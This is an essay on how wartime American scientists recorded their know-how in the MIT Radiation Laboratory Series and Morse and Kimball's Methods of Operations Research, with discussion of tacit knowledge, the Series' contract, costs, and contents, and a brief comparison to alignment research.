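# Writing down wartime know-how: the Radiation Laboratory Series and Morse and Kimball's Methods of Operations Research

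## The two wartime groups and the knowledge they had to record

At the end of the Second World War, two groups of American scientists wrote down what they had learned. The Radiation Laboratory (Rad Lab) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had spent five years developing microwave radar. Its staff produced the MIT Radiation Laboratory Series, 27 technical volumes and an index, which McGraw-Hill published between 1947 and 1953. The US Navy's Operations Research Group had spent the war studying how ships and aircraft used their equipment, especially against submarines. Its leader, the physicist Philip Morse, and the chemist George Kimball compiled the group's methods into a short textbook, Methods of Operations Research, which was classified at first and was published openly in 1951.

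Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of checking that they do. The field is young, and its researchers, like the wartime groups, learn much of their craft on the job, in a few organisations and partly in private. This raises the questions of what they have yet to write down and whether the wartime groups offer them a model.

### Radar and the Radiation Laboratory

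A pulse radar finds things by timing echoes. The transmitter sends out a burst of radio waves lasting about a millionth of a second and stops, then the receiver picks up any echoes. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, and an echo that returns after a time t has gone to the object and back, so the object is at a distance of ct/2. Each microsecond of delay corresponds to about 150 metres, and the echo from an aircraft 15 kilometres away arrives after 100 microseconds. The antenna concentrates the waves into a beam, and the operator finds the object's direction from where the beam is pointing. A cathode-ray tube displays the echo as a bright spot, or blip. Vannevar Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency that paid for the Rad Lab. In a foreword to Keith Henney's *Index* (1953), the last volume of the Series, he traced the method to 1925,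 when Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve of the Carnegie Institution timed short pulses reflected from the upper atmosphere to measure its height.

The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Most American radar sets of 1940 worked at wavelengths of more than a metre. At 1.5 metres, a beam six degrees wide needs an antenna about 15 metres across. At 10 centimetres, a one-metre dish gives the same beam, and an aircraft can carry it. Engineers in several countries understood this, but they had no tube that generated enough power at such short wavelengths, called microwaves. The best American tube, the klystron, gave about one watt at 10 centimetres. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, at the University of Birmingham, built the cavity magnetron, a copper block with hollows in which circling electrons set up microwaves. A British mission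 under Henry Tizard took one to the United States that autumn, and at Bell Telephone Laboratories it produced about 15 kilowatts.

The American committee in charge of microwave work wanted a central laboratory to exploit the device. It first planned to use a Carnegie Institution laboratory in Washington, but another defence project had already moved in and would need the spare room. The committee then turned to a hangar at an Army airfield in the city, but the Army withdrew the space. Bush and the committee's chairman, Alfred Loomis, asked Karl Compton, the president of MIT, whether he could find 11,000 square feet of floor and a hangar at Boston's airport. Compton confirmed within a few hours that he could. The laboratory was called the "Radiation Laboratory" to disguise its purpose by suggesting nuclear physics. About 15 physicists met there on 10 November 1940. The committee had chosen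 physicists partly because industry was already taking the radio engineers, and partly because hardly any engineers had training in microwaves either. The laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, recalled in Henney's volume that most of the newcomers had never before heard of microwaves or of detecting aircraft by radio.

They had a crude radar set working in a shack on an MIT roof by mid-January 1941 and another flying in an Army bomber by March. The staff passed 400 at the time of Pearl Harbor and was just under 4,000 when the war ended. By then the laboratory had worked on about 100 models of radar for use on land, at sea and in the air. Manufacturers had made more than $1.5 billion worth of equipment that originated there, and another $1 billion worth was on order.

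DuBridge thought "research" was a misleading word for most of the laboratory's work. He listed eleven functions, and research on microwaves was only one of them and a small part of the total. The rest included developing components, helping manufacturers to design for production, running trials (sometimes in battle), training crews and carrying their complaints back to the designers. Parts for microwave radar did not exist in 1940, so the laboratory's two largest divisions worked only on developing them. Much of the relevant knowledge was also outside MIT. When the laboratory sent an early night-fighter set to England in June 1941, trials showed that its transmitter was more powerful than the British one but its receiver was worse. Engineers then combined the American transmitter with the British receiver, and the resulting set outperformed both. Anyone who wanted to record what was known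 about microwave radar in 1945 had to gather it from component groups, factories and airfields, and from both Britain and the United States.

### The Operations Research Group

Operations research, the other group's subject, also grew out of radar. According to *The Origins of OR*, a history by the operations research society INFORMS, "operational research" first meant the scientific work of fitting new radar into Royal Air Force tactics. By 1941 the British used the term for any scientific help to officers planning operations, whether or not it involved technology.

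The American Navy took up the idea in March 1942, while German submarines were torpedoing hundreds of ships off the East Coast. Captain Wilder Baker, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's new antisubmarine unit, asked Morse to bring together scientists who could work out better ways of finding and sinking U-boats, according to CNA, the research organisation that descends from the group. Morse had seven scientists within a month. They soon had a mathematical theory of search, but to recommend flight patterns, altitudes and the spacing of aircraft, they needed to know how far away a crew could spot a submarine, and they did not trust the reports of that distance. Morse therefore proposed sending civilians to the bases. The Navy resisted, but by July five of his analysts were there, according to CNA. By 1945, 43 of them had served in 15 commands.

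Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, define the subject as a scientific method of giving executives a quantitative basis for decisions about the operations under their control. They distinguish it from the work of a development laboratory, where engineers advise the people who build equipment. An operations research worker advises the people who use it, and should therefore report to the officer who will make the decision, never to a research department. The worker should leave the decision to that officer, who has to weigh morale, politics and tradition as well as the numbers.

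A case from the Pacific shows the difference. In the summer and autumn of 1944, American submarines were meeting more and more Japanese aircraft, and many crews came to believe that the aircraft were homing on the submarines' radar. Some switched their warning sets off. A weapons laboratory might have begun work on a radar that was harder to detect. The Navy's analysts instead compared the number of aircraft contacts per day with the radar on and with it off. After allowing for the fact that radar detects aircraft farther away than a lookout can, they found no difference, so the fear had no basis and the crews needed no new equipment.

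Most of the group's mathematics was of about that difficulty. INFORMS describes much wartime work as collecting data and doing basic statistics, with search theory as one of the exceptions, and Morse and Kimball agree that the studies with striking effects were seldom complicated. The answers had not been found earlier because nobody had looked at the problem in the right way. By the summer of 1945 the analysts had put practically all the important operational records of the naval war on punched cards, but their skill in choosing what to ask of those records was harder to write down. The group mostly wrote memoranda to single officers and studies that sometimes went to only one or two offices, each answering somebody's immediate problem.

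### The two publications

DuBridge wrote that the Series was meant to tell the essentials of the laboratory's own technical work and to compile a reasonably complete account of radar technique in all the Allied laboratories at the end of the war. The volumes cover topics from complete radar and navigation systems to magnetrons, antennas, receivers, displays and the mechanical linkages inside computing devices. Fifty-three authors have their names on the jackets, and hundreds of people contributed. An Office of Publications inside the laboratory prepared most of the manuscripts in about a year.

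The Navy's book is much shorter. The 1951 edition, published jointly by MIT's Technology Press and Wiley, has 158 large pages. Its eight chapters go from probability and measures of effectiveness (numbers chosen to measure how well an operation does its job) through tactics and gunnery to experiments with equipment and the organisation of a research group. The first version, which was classified, came out just after the war. For the open edition, Morse and Kimball changed a few examples and rewrote the first and last chapters with industry and civilian government in mind. They wrote in the preface that the book should carry either no authors' names or several pages of them, since various people had written parts of it during and just after the war. INFORMS's *Who Was Philip McCord Morse?* calls it the first operations research textbook in the United States.

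*Methods of Operations Research* was the general volume in a larger body of writing by the group. Charles Sternhell and Alan Thorndike, two of the group's analysts, edited a statistical history of the submarine war in 1946. Bernard Koopman set out the theory of search, the group's most developed piece of mathematics, in *Search and Screening*. The Navy kept it classified for more than a decade, according to CNA, so readers who could buy the general volume in 1951 could not buy Koopman's.

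### Tacit knowledge and codification

Tacit knowledge here means what a practitioner can do or judge but has not put into words, whether or not anyone could. Codification means putting know-how into words, formulas, tables or procedures that others can learn from. This definition of codification is a little stricter than the common one. New World Encyclopedia's *Michael Polanyi* applies the word to any conversion of tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, so a private notebook counts as codification even if nobody else can learn from it.

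Knowledge can be missing from the public record for quite different reasons, and the wartime groups met at least three of them.

Some know-how stays unwritten only because nobody has taken the time to write it up. For *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) drew on letters, notes, informal memoranda and even conversations, material whose status, they wrote, "verged on that of folklore". The sources were so scattered that the two gave up on citing them. The people who held this knowledge had had more pressing things to do during the war.

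People sometimes cannot share what they know because it is secret. Such knowledge may already be in words, in which case it is not tacit, and people need only clearance to share it. American radar engineers did not know that the cavity magnetron existed until the Tizard mission, though its makers could describe it and had drawings of it. Bell Telephone Laboratories was delivering copies within months of the British handing over a specimen. The Americans also kept radar secret from one another. Compton recalled in Henney's volume that at Army manoeuvres in the autumn of 1940, even generals could not approach the radar unless they were directly concerned with its operation.

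And sometimes people may be unable to put a skill into words. Late in the war, German submarines began to run submerged with only a breathing tube, the Schnorchel, above the water. The tube was so small that it produced a blip on only some sweeps of the radar beam. The Navy's analysts could measure the fraction of sweeps that gave a blip at each range, but they had to make a reasonable assumption about how many blips an operator needed to recognise a submarine. An operator could presumably recognise one without being able to state that number or say what distinguished its blips from the clutter around them.

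Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the standard description of this last kind of case. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist stays upright without knowing how, and can ride perfectly well while holding an entirely wrong theory of how it is done. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist has focal awareness of the ride as a whole, but only subsidiary awareness of the many small muscular movements that make it possible. Nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once, so a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. Polanyi argues that recognition works in the same way. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but the lists are useless until they have learned to apply them at the bedside.

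Polanyi still sees some use in writing down a skill. Motion studies can pick out some of its movements and so help in training, and taking a pattern apart deepens a person's understanding of it if they then put it back together. But the analysis leaves out the knack of coordination. Every instruction leaves a gap that pupils have to close by their own effort, and when they succeed, they have discovered something the teacher could not tell them.

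The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that the single label has hidden several things, in his own earlier work as well as in Polanyi's. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear and so never mentions it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collins holds that science could in principle make it explicit.
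- Collective tacit knowledge depends on belonging to a society. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes someone who shares the customers' standards. Collins sees no way of making this explicit by steps from what anyone knows now, though he does not rule out that a genius will find one.

The three usually occur together, and they feel alike to a learner because each seems to require time with someone who already has the knowledge. The radar operator's judgement probably combined a trick that experienced operators forgot to pass on, a trained eye, and the crew's shared sense of how unsure an operator could be and still be right to raise an alarm.

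Collins finds relational tacit knowledge less interesting in theory than collective tacit knowledge. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, examines the relational kind because it draws attention to ambiguities in how tacit and explicit knowledge are related. For instance, a blueprint in a safe is explicit to its owner but, in Collins's terms, tacit to everyone else. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins confuses "collective" with "social", since his evidence shows people interacting but not that a group has knowledge beyond what its members have. The objection has philosophical force, but it matters less to someone writing a manual, because on either view a newcomer picks up the standards by dealing with the people who hold them.

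The relational kind matters most for the wartime books, since it covers both the Navy's folklore and the magnetron. Collins says that people can easily make it explicit, "at least a bit at a time". Time, pay and security clearance remove some of the obstacles, but they do not help an expert notice what a stranger needs to be told, and in 1945 both groups were writing for strangers.

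## Setting up an office to write the Series

Isidor Rabi, a physicist and associate director of the Rad Lab, had the idea for the Series in the autumn of 1944, when the war in Europe seemed nearly over. He wanted the laboratory to write up its work on microwaves. Louis Ridenour, who had run the division for airborne radar, became editor-in-chief, and he described the job from start to finish in Henney's volume. Because he was in charge, his account is the best guide to the dates, the contract and the money. It is less reliable on the quarrels, because he wrote it to mark the end of the Series and thanked almost everyone he mentioned.

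### Reasons for writing

The journalist Robert Buderi's 1996 history of radar, *The Invention That Changed the World*, reports a motive that Ridenour left out. Rabi thought that five years of wartime work had advanced subjects such as antenna design and microwave circuits by about twenty ordinary years. The Rad Lab was an emergency organisation, and its managers were already planning to shut it down. Bell Telephone Laboratories was permanent and, in Ridenour's judgement, by far the most important of the industrial laboratories working on radar. According to Buderi, Rabi feared that if the Rad Lab's staff dispersed without a systematic record, Bell would be the only place that still had the knowledge.

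The public reasons were broader. In a foreword to the technical volumes, which Kent Lundberg of MIT reproduces, DuBridge wrote that the material might be of great value to science and engineering and that the laboratory should publish it as soon as security allowed. Bush hoped that a full record would keep later researchers from repeating approaches that had already failed. The historian Chris Bissell, whom Lundberg also quotes, sees the Series as a political statement too, that the United States would lead the world in science and technology after the war. Bissell may be right about how the books looked from abroad, but Ridenour mentions no such aim.

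President Roosevelt had also told every federal agency to write the history of its wartime work. On 17 November 1944 he asked Bush how the government could make wartime contributions to science known to the world as soon as military security permitted, as recorded in Bush's reply (Office of Scientific Research and Development, 1945). OSRD ended up with three kinds of record: summary reports for authorised readers, a history for the public, and technical monographs, which included the Series. The Rad Lab had brought in a historian, Henry Guerlac, who wrote the laboratory's own history, but in 1953 DuBridge reported that there was still no means of publishing it.

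### The false start

According to Ridenour, the planners drew up some preliminary outlines in the autumn of 1944, only for books on basic microwave theory and technique. They put the work aside that winter, when heavy fighting made it clear that the war was not over, and resumed it in the late spring of 1945. Ridenour was appointed in May, the month Germany surrendered, and the real work began on about 1 June.

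In Buderi's less orderly account, work began in late 1944, and staff objected to writing while men were still fighting. During the Battle of the Bulge, the German counter-attack that December, some confronted Rabi about what they saw as a misuse of effort. The historian Louis Brown adds that Rabi went to Los Alamos, the atomic bomb laboratory, for a while to escape the criticism. Buderi says the opposition disappeared only when Japan surrendered in August 1945.

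The accounts probably differ partly over what counts as a start. Work on outlines began in 1944, but the Series had no editor with an office and a staff until the following June. Ridenour is the better witness on the date of his own appointment. Buderi's story of the protest is easy to believe, and Ridenour had good reason to leave it out when thanking his colleagues in print. Ridenour blamed the halt on the news from Europe, but the news and the protest could both have caused it, since the protesters were reacting to the same battle.

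Ridenour admits that progress was slow even after June 1945. Most of the staff, he writes, "understandably" cared more about continuing their technical work than about reporting on work already done. They still had equipment to finish for the war with Japan. Gerald Tape, a physicist at the laboratory's British branch, had come home on 1 June expecting to leave for the Pacific in October. George Valley was the first member of the technical staff to join the Office of Publications.

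### Keeping writers in a closing laboratory

Peace freed people to write but also to leave, and in the autumn of 1945 the laboratory was helping them leave. In *Gerald F. Tape*, an interview for an engineering history archive, Tape (1991) recalled that after some odd jobs on write-ups about radar he moved to the placement office, where he helped staff find graduate student places or university faculty posts. Meanwhile, the Office of Publications had to persuade some of the same people to stay.

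Ridenour wrote that for many, staying to write meant postponing or losing a fellowship, a professorship or a job in industry. Among those who stayed was the physicist Edward Purcell, who had led the laboratory's group for advanced developments. He remained on leave from Harvard until July 1946, according to *Edward Mills Purcell* (Pound, 2000), a memoir by a colleague who also stayed to write.

Writing for the Series unexpectedly led Purcell to a discovery. His group had moved radar to a wavelength of 1.25 centimetres, and in the spring of 1944 the range of the new sets had dropped as the weather grew warmer and more humid, because water vapour was absorbing the waves. A water molecule has two energy states that differ by the energy of one quantum of radiation at about that wavelength, so the molecules take energy out of the beam. Writing this up made Purcell wonder whether atomic nuclei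 in a strong magnetic field would absorb radio waves in a similar way. He, Robert Pound and Henry Torrey, who was also writing for the Series, looked for the effect on evenings and weekends, mostly with idle Rad Lab equipment and a magnet borrowed from Harvard. On 15 December 1945 they detected absorption by protons in paraffin wax. This was nuclear magnetic resonance, which later became the basis of MRI scanning, and Purcell shared the 1952 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. This is only one case, and nobody could have planned it, but it counts against the protesters' assumption that time spent writing was lost to research.

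Charles Newton, an advertising copywriter and a university friend of Ridenour's, managed production. He and his colleagues estimated that they would need about 75 typists at the peak, about 100 draftsmen for the line drawings, and a ton and a half of paper. Ridenour called these estimates surprisingly accurate. According to Buderi, about 250 laboratory staff stayed on as editors and authors. Newton (1983), in the oral history *Charles Newton*, remembered 200 draftsmen and 200 writers. Ridenour's number for the draftsmen is safer, because Newton was speaking almost forty years later and also put the whole laboratory at about 1,500 people, well under half of DuBridge's figure.

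A parallel project at Los Alamos shows how easily the work could have stalled. In August 1945 the laboratory planned a technical series of 17 volumes and named an editor for each. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), written in 1946 and 1947, reports that Hans Bethe and David Inglis, the two physicists in overall charge, were about to leave and handed over soon after the start. One of their two successors left in the late summer of 1946. Many authors who had gone home were unwilling or unable to finish what they had promised, and those who remained had a current research programme to run. By January 1947 two volumes were complete and another was two-thirds complete.

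The Rad Lab's authors had the same reasons to leave as those at Los Alamos, but their lab closed at the end of 1945, so the people who stayed had no new radar to build, and OSRD paid them solely to write. Los Alamos also had far more to keep secret, though Truslow and Smith blame the delays there on authors leaving and on competing work rather than on security.

### The contract

Ridenour thought outlining the books and finding authors was difficult but fairly straightforward. The formal arrangements for publication gave him much more trouble, mainly because nobody had done anything like it before.

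The Rad Lab's managers first had to decide who would print the books. Because the lab ran on a federal contract, they needed approval from the Government Printing Office, which prints the government's own documents. Officials there decided that a commercial publisher would be quicker. Ridenour's group then approached the leading technical publishers, received proposals from three, and chose McGraw-Hill because its terms were the best for the government.

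Next, somebody had to sign the publishing contract as the author. MIT held the contract for running the laboratory, so it became the legal "author". It was promising to deliver manuscripts by hundreds of individuals, most of whom would soon be working somewhere else, and it could rely only on their good faith. Ridenour wrote that the negotiations could easily have collapsed at this point. He credited James Killian, MIT's vice-president, and Curtis Benjamin, his counterpart at McGraw-Hill, with saving them. They had a signed contract on 14 November 1945, more than five months after the authors had started work and less than seven weeks before the laboratory closed.

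MIT had taken this kind of risk for the laboratory before. In the spring of 1941, the universities that had lent physicists to the Rad Lab wanted to know whether the physicists would be away for a second year, but Congress did not vote the money until the end of June. Before the vote, MIT guaranteed half a million dollars towards the staff's appointments. The laboratory needed about twice that, and Compton persuaded John D. Rockefeller Jr. to guarantee the other half.

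Under the contract, McGraw-Hill paid for composing, printing and binding. The royalties that would normally go to authors went to the United States Treasury, because the Treasury had paid for the writing.

McGraw-Hill could hold the copyright on each volume for only ten years after publication. Ordinary American copyright then lasted 28 years and could be renewed for another 28. Ridenour said the short term was in the public interest. Irvin Stewart had chaired the committee on publication whose report accompanied Bush's reply to Roosevelt's letter. In his 1948 history of OSRD, he gave the general rule that copyright on its technical monographs should last no longer than was reasonably necessary to secure a first edition. A publisher needs some protection before it will pay to typeset a specialised book. After ten years anyone could reprint the books, which also suited Rabi's wish to keep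 the knowledge out of a single company's hands.

### Checking the manuscripts

Each volume had to pass a security review, even though the armed services had declassified much radar material by the end of 1945. A special committee of officers from the Army, the Navy and the Army Air Forces first went through the outlines with the editors. They struck out each doubtful entry or established that it covered only unclassified material. When the manuscripts arrived, the committee checked that the authors had kept to what had been agreed.

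Because the committee reviewed outlines before chapters were written, authors did not spend weeks on a chapter only to lose it. Ridenour reported that security clearance, usually troublesome, caused very little difficulty. Los Alamos, by contrast, reviewed reports that its scientists had already written, and many of them needed careful rewriting to remove secret information or signs of a secret application. A drawback of reviewing outlines is that readers of the finished Series cannot tell which topics the committee cut from them.

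The second compulsory review concerned patents. The government held patents on wartime inventions, and a careless sentence about who had invented something, or when, could have helped someone challenge them. OSRD's patent adviser, Captain R. A. Lavender, helped set up the procedure, and John Batchelor read most of the manuscripts. Much of the final paperwork for both reviews was unfinished when the Office of Publications closed, and OSRD's staff at MIT and in Washington had to complete it.

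Much of the material had come from outside the Rad Lab, so the editors chose to arrange other checks to make sure they reported it fully and correctly. B. V. Bowden, from the British Air Commission in Washington, joined the editorial staff to help with British work. He obtained British documents, looked for important work that the Americans had overlooked, and wrote some of the text. For American work, the editors could consult the Army and Navy liaison offices and the groups of engineers that most of the large manufacturers kept at the laboratory.

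Bell Laboratories did the most thorough outside reading. Mervin Kelly, its executive vice-president, arranged for Bell staff to read and comment on manuscripts before publication, and Ridenour found their comments very helpful in catching mistakes and omissions. If Buderi is right about Rabi's motive, Bell was helping to correct a work that Rabi had proposed partly to keep Bell from having the field to itself. Ridenour gives no hint that anyone at Bell objected. Bell had reason to want an accurate account, since much of the work it described was Bell's.

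With so many authors, the same quantity could easily have appeared under different symbols in different volumes, and a reader moving from the book on antennas to the book on receivers would have had to relearn the notation. The editors could find no suitable technical style manual, so a group under the physicist Leon Linford wrote one with the help of Monica Stevens, a style expert whom McGraw-Hill had lent to the office.

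### What the Series cost

The Rad Lab's own budget covered the Office of Publications until the end of 1945, and Ridenour gives no separate figure for the office's cost. OSRD set aside $500,000 to keep the office going by itself from January to June 1946, by which time the planners expected to have all the manuscripts and illustrations ready.

Buderi gives $495,024 as the total cost of the project. This is so close to the sum OSRD set aside that it is probably what the office spent out of that sum. If so, it covers only the last six months of paid work and omits the previous seven.

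The 27 technical volumes have more than 16,000 pages, according to Physics Today's *The Radiation Laboratory Series* (1951). By Buderi's figure, preparing them cost just under $31 a page, or about $18,300 a volume. The true cost was higher, because these figures leave out the work done in 1945, McGraw-Hill's production costs, the time of the reviewers at Bell and in the armed services, and any unpaid work the authors did after June 1946. OSRD also bought about 400 copies of each volume, mainly for people who received the laboratory's official summary reports and for the Library of Congress to exchange with other countries. Buderi's total was only about a thirtieth of one per cent of the value of the equipment that manufacturers had made from the laboratory's designs.

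By January 1953 the Treasury had received $132,367 in royalties, or 27 per cent of the $495,024 direct cost of preparing the manuscripts and illustrations. Ridenour thought that royalties might eventually repay the whole amount, but this was optimistic. In May 1951 Physics Today had reported payments of over $80,000, so the Treasury had received at most about $52,000 in the following twenty months. At that pace, repaying the remaining $363,000 would have taken until late 1964. But the copyright on 24 of the 27 volumes would have run out by the end of 1959, and sales of technical books usually fall as they age.

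McGraw-Hill estimated that the arrangement had saved the government about $260,000 compared with issuing the same material as official technical reports. The publisher had a stake in the result, and Physics Today printed the estimate without explaining how it was calculated.

### Late volumes and unpaid work

The office did not finish on time. Buderi writes that most of the manuscripts were complete when the Rad Lab closed on 31 December 1945, but Ridenour says only that the outlines were substantially complete by then and that writing was well under way. Ridenour's version fits better with the half-million dollars that OSRD had just set aside for preparing manuscripts, and with DuBridge's account that the staff completed the bulk of the manuscript in the six to nine months after the war. When the money ran out in the middle of 1946, several books still needed a good deal of writing and editing.

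The authors did this in their spare time and without pay, and they could expect nothing from sales because the royalties went to the Treasury. They also had proofs to correct while starting new jobs in other cities. MIT had no power over them, a problem that had nearly prevented the contract and now mattered in practice. Ridenour reported that they did all of the work in the end, but it took years. Lundberg lists five technical volumes published in 1947, fifteen in 1948, four in 1949, one in 1950 and two in 1951. One of the last two contained the chapter on water vapour that had set Purcell thinking in the autumn of 1945. By the time it appeared, his discovery had been in print for about five years.

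The index came out later still, in 1953, more than seven years after the Rad Lab had closed. Linford was supposed to prepare it while the office was open, but he could not finish it until the last manuscripts were in, and by then his job left him no time. Keith Henney, an editor at McGraw-Hill's parent company, took it over. He first thought he could merge the indexes of the 27 volumes, but their authors had made them in different ways. Some were long and others sparse, and an entry such as "amplifier", clear in a single book, was useless in an index to all of them. Henney added qualifying words to many thousands of entries and cut others that were no longer important. He also removed the names of all authors and of most companies and laboratories. Lundberg, who uses the books to trace the history of control engineering, regrets the missing names because readers cannot use the index to find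 where the Series discusses Harry Nyquist, the Bell engineer whose stability test for feedback systems its authors relied on.

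## Choosing what went into the volumes

The editors divided the subject by component and technique instead of describing the Rad Lab's 100 or so models of radar one at a time. Magnetrons, mixers and amplifiers, for example, each have their own volume. The 1944 outlines had only books of this kind. The editors later added four volumes on whole systems and some on specialised techniques, such as mechanical computing linkages.

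### The plan of the 27 volumes

The editors numbered the volumes but did not group them. Sorted by subject, they are:

| Subject | Volumes |
|---|---|
| Whole systems | 1 Radar System Engineering; 2 Radar Aids to Navigation; 3 Radar Beacons; 4 Loran |
| Generating power | 5 Pulse Generators; 6 Microwave Magnetrons; 7 Klystrons and Microwave Triodes |
| Carrying, measuring and radiating microwaves | 8 Principles of Microwave Circuits; 9 Microwave Transmission Circuits; 10 Waveguide Handbook; 11 Technique of Microwave Measurements; 12 Microwave Antenna Theory and Design; 13 Propagation of Short Radio Waves; 14 Microwave Duplexers; 26 Radar Scanners and Radomes |
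| Receiving | 15 Crystal Rectifiers; 16 Microwave Mixers; 23 Microwave Receivers; 24 Threshold Signals |
| General electronics | 17 Components Handbook; 18 Vacuum Tube Amplifiers; 19 Waveforms; 20 Electronic Time Measurements; 21 Electronic Instruments; 22 Cathode Ray Tube Displays |
| Control and computing | 25 Theory of Servomechanisms; 27 Computing Mechanisms and Linkages |

An announcement in *Nature* in May 1946 gave the reason for this plan. The books would treat the advances made in radar "as the basis for the new electronics" rather than as contributions to radar. (It promised 29 titles and an index, so the editors must have dropped or merged two.) A radar set went out of date when a better one replaced it, but an amplifier for very short pulses was useful to anyone who worked with such pulses. *Waveforms*, for example, has chapters on counting pulses, dividing frequencies and doing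 arithmetic with electrical signals, none of which is specific to radar. By 1953, according to Henney, engineers and scientists were applying much of the Series to work unrelated to radar.

The plan also suited the writers. The laboratory had developed components separately from sets, which DuBridge thought had let the component groups concentrate and had helped to standardise parts. Editors who wanted a book on magnetrons or crystal rectifiers could therefore turn to a group that had spent years on little else.

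This arrangement made the series less useful to anyone who wanted to learn how to design a whole radar. DuBridge counted the SCR-584, a set for aiming anti-aircraft guns, among the laboratory's greatest successes, but it has no volume of its own. A reader could look up the types of parts it used in half a dozen books and still not learn why its designers had combined them as they did. Books about components also had little room for the work of the system groups, which DuBridge described as matching what the components could do to what the war seemed likely to require, often before the Army or Navy had asked, and then doing some "strenuous 'selling'" to the services.

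Knight's *MIT Radiation Laboratory Series* (2013) lists the books' chapters with their authors and page numbers, which show how much room the editors gave to design as a whole. The chapter of worked examples in *Radar System Engineering* takes up 38 pages. Loran, a long-range navigation system and the laboratory's only major work outside microwaves, is the only project with a book to itself. That book includes a 33-page history of the project, a chapter on future trends, and appendices on the ground stations and on the Navy office that made the charts.

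Dividing the series by technique also produced some repetition. H. B. Huntington wrote or helped write about supersonic delay lines in three volumes. These devices delay a signal by sending it through a material as sound.

### Inside *Microwave Magnetrons*

*Microwave Magnetrons* (Collins 1948) describes the material its authors had to work from. (George Collins was Ridenour's deputy, and is not the sociologist Harry Collins.) More than forty physicists and engineers at the Rad Lab had spent over four years on magnetrons, and they and other laboratories had produced more than twenty types. Their written reports were disconnected and incomplete, and much of the information existed only in their heads and notebooks. Collins's rule was that the book should include everything a reader needed "to make a magnetron". Beyond that, the authors chose material by how useful it might be in future. Because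 they could not be sure of this, they tended to put in too much.

The electrons in a magnetron come from a heated cathode on the axis of the copper block. A high voltage draws them outwards, a magnetic field along the axis bends their paths so that they circle the cathode, and they give up energy to the cavities in the copper. The cavities are coupled and can oscillate in several patterns, called modes, each with its own frequency, but a designer wants only one mode.

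After an introduction, the book has about 160 pages on the cavities and their modes. Nearly 200 pages follow on how the electrons and the field act on each other, how oscillation starts and where noise comes from. The next 160 pages turn this into rules for choosing dimensions, cathodes and magnets, and about 90 more cover tuning the tube and keeping its frequency steady. The last part, "Practice", covers construction and measurement and catalogues typical tubes in 150 pages.

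Workshop experience enters before that last part. In the chapter on steady frequency, F. F. Rieke describes attaching a second cavity to the magnetron. This cavity has to be big enough to keep the electric field inside it below the level at which it would spark. For a rectangular cavity, the theory gives the smallest safe volume as

V = 4QλP / (πε₀cE²),

where λ is the wavelength, P the power lost in the cavity, E the strongest permissible field, c the speed of light and ε₀ the electric constant. Q is 2π times the energy stored divided by the energy lost in each cycle. With a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a Q of 500, a loss of 50 kilowatts and a limit of 30,000 volts per centimetre, the answer is 132 cubic centimetres. Rieke then adds that experience shows this to be too small by a factor of about four. He does not derive the factor, and a reader with only the formula would have built a cavity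 that sparked.

### What the construction chapter adds

J. R. Feldmeier's chapter on construction has much more of this kind of knowledge. He counts about 150 operations in making a typical magnetron. Mistakes in most of them are easy to see and correct, but carelessness in about 25 will ruin the tube.

Copper is a good example. The theory of the cavities requires only its conductivity, but the builder also needs copper without oxygen in it, because grains of copper oxide can leave the metal porous after repeated heating, and then the tube leaks. Feldmeier warns that copper sold as oxygen-free may not be. When a manufacturer draws it into a bar, oxide scale can get into the metal, so that one end of the bar is good and the other bad. A builder can often recognise bad copper after soldering it in hydrogen, because it soaks up nearly all the solder and turns a peculiar orange, with a granular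 look. Good copper sometimes looks much the same, especially after overheating.

The order of the work also matters, because the solder for each new joint has to melt at a temperature that the earlier joints can stand. The finished tube also has to survive baking at about 450 °C while pumps empty it. Feldmeier's table lists 35 solders that flow between 630 and 1,082 °C but none that flow between 400 and 629 °C. Without a suitable solder just above the baking temperature, a builder could not make the last joint by putting a tube with glass parts into an evenly heated furnace. For one small tube, the 2J42, builders soldered on the glass-bearing parts first, with the glass shielded. They then put in the cathode, centred it through a hole at the other end, and closed the hole with a copper plug. An electric current heated only the plug, so the cathode stayed below 100 °C.

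For some steps, Feldmeier could only describe signs to look for. A sound seal between glass and the alloy Kovar is smoky grey, while a heavy black oxide on the metal is likely to make the seal leak. Whether the glass glows when touched with a spark coil shows roughly how good the vacuum is. He calls the final pumping and heating "to some extent an art" and offers his own schedule of temperatures and pressures as one that has worked.

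The *Components Handbook* serves a different reader. Its chapters cover wires, resistors, transformers, potentiometers, motors, relays, receiving tubes and other parts, most of which an engineer would choose and order rather than make. *Technique of Microwave Measurements* is arranged by what the reader wants to measure (power, frequency, impedance or attenuation) rather than by device, and an appendix lists manufacturers of microwave equipment. *Microwave Magnetrons* still has its own chapter on measurement, because magnetron builders need to determine things specific to the tube, such as which mode it is oscillating in.

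### Failed designs

In Henney's volume, Bush expressed the hope that the wartime record would spare later researchers the same failures. He was referring to all of OSRD's documentation, not only the Series, and he wrote in 1953, when the technical volumes were already in print, so his hope cannot have guided their authors. It is still a fair standard for the books, and *Microwave Magnetrons* partly meets it.

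Rieke reports one clear failure. Builders could put the stabilising cavity against the magnetron, joined to it through a slot, which should have given a much wider tuning range. At high degrees of stabilisation, this design needed a resistor to suppress unwanted modes. In experimental tubes, the builders ran a line from the slot through a vacuum seal to a resistor outside, but the resistor had to keep the right value over a wide band of frequencies or it would introduce new resonances. They found no entirely satisfactory way to meet this requirement. Rieke gives the circuit and a drawing, so a later engineer could continue the work.

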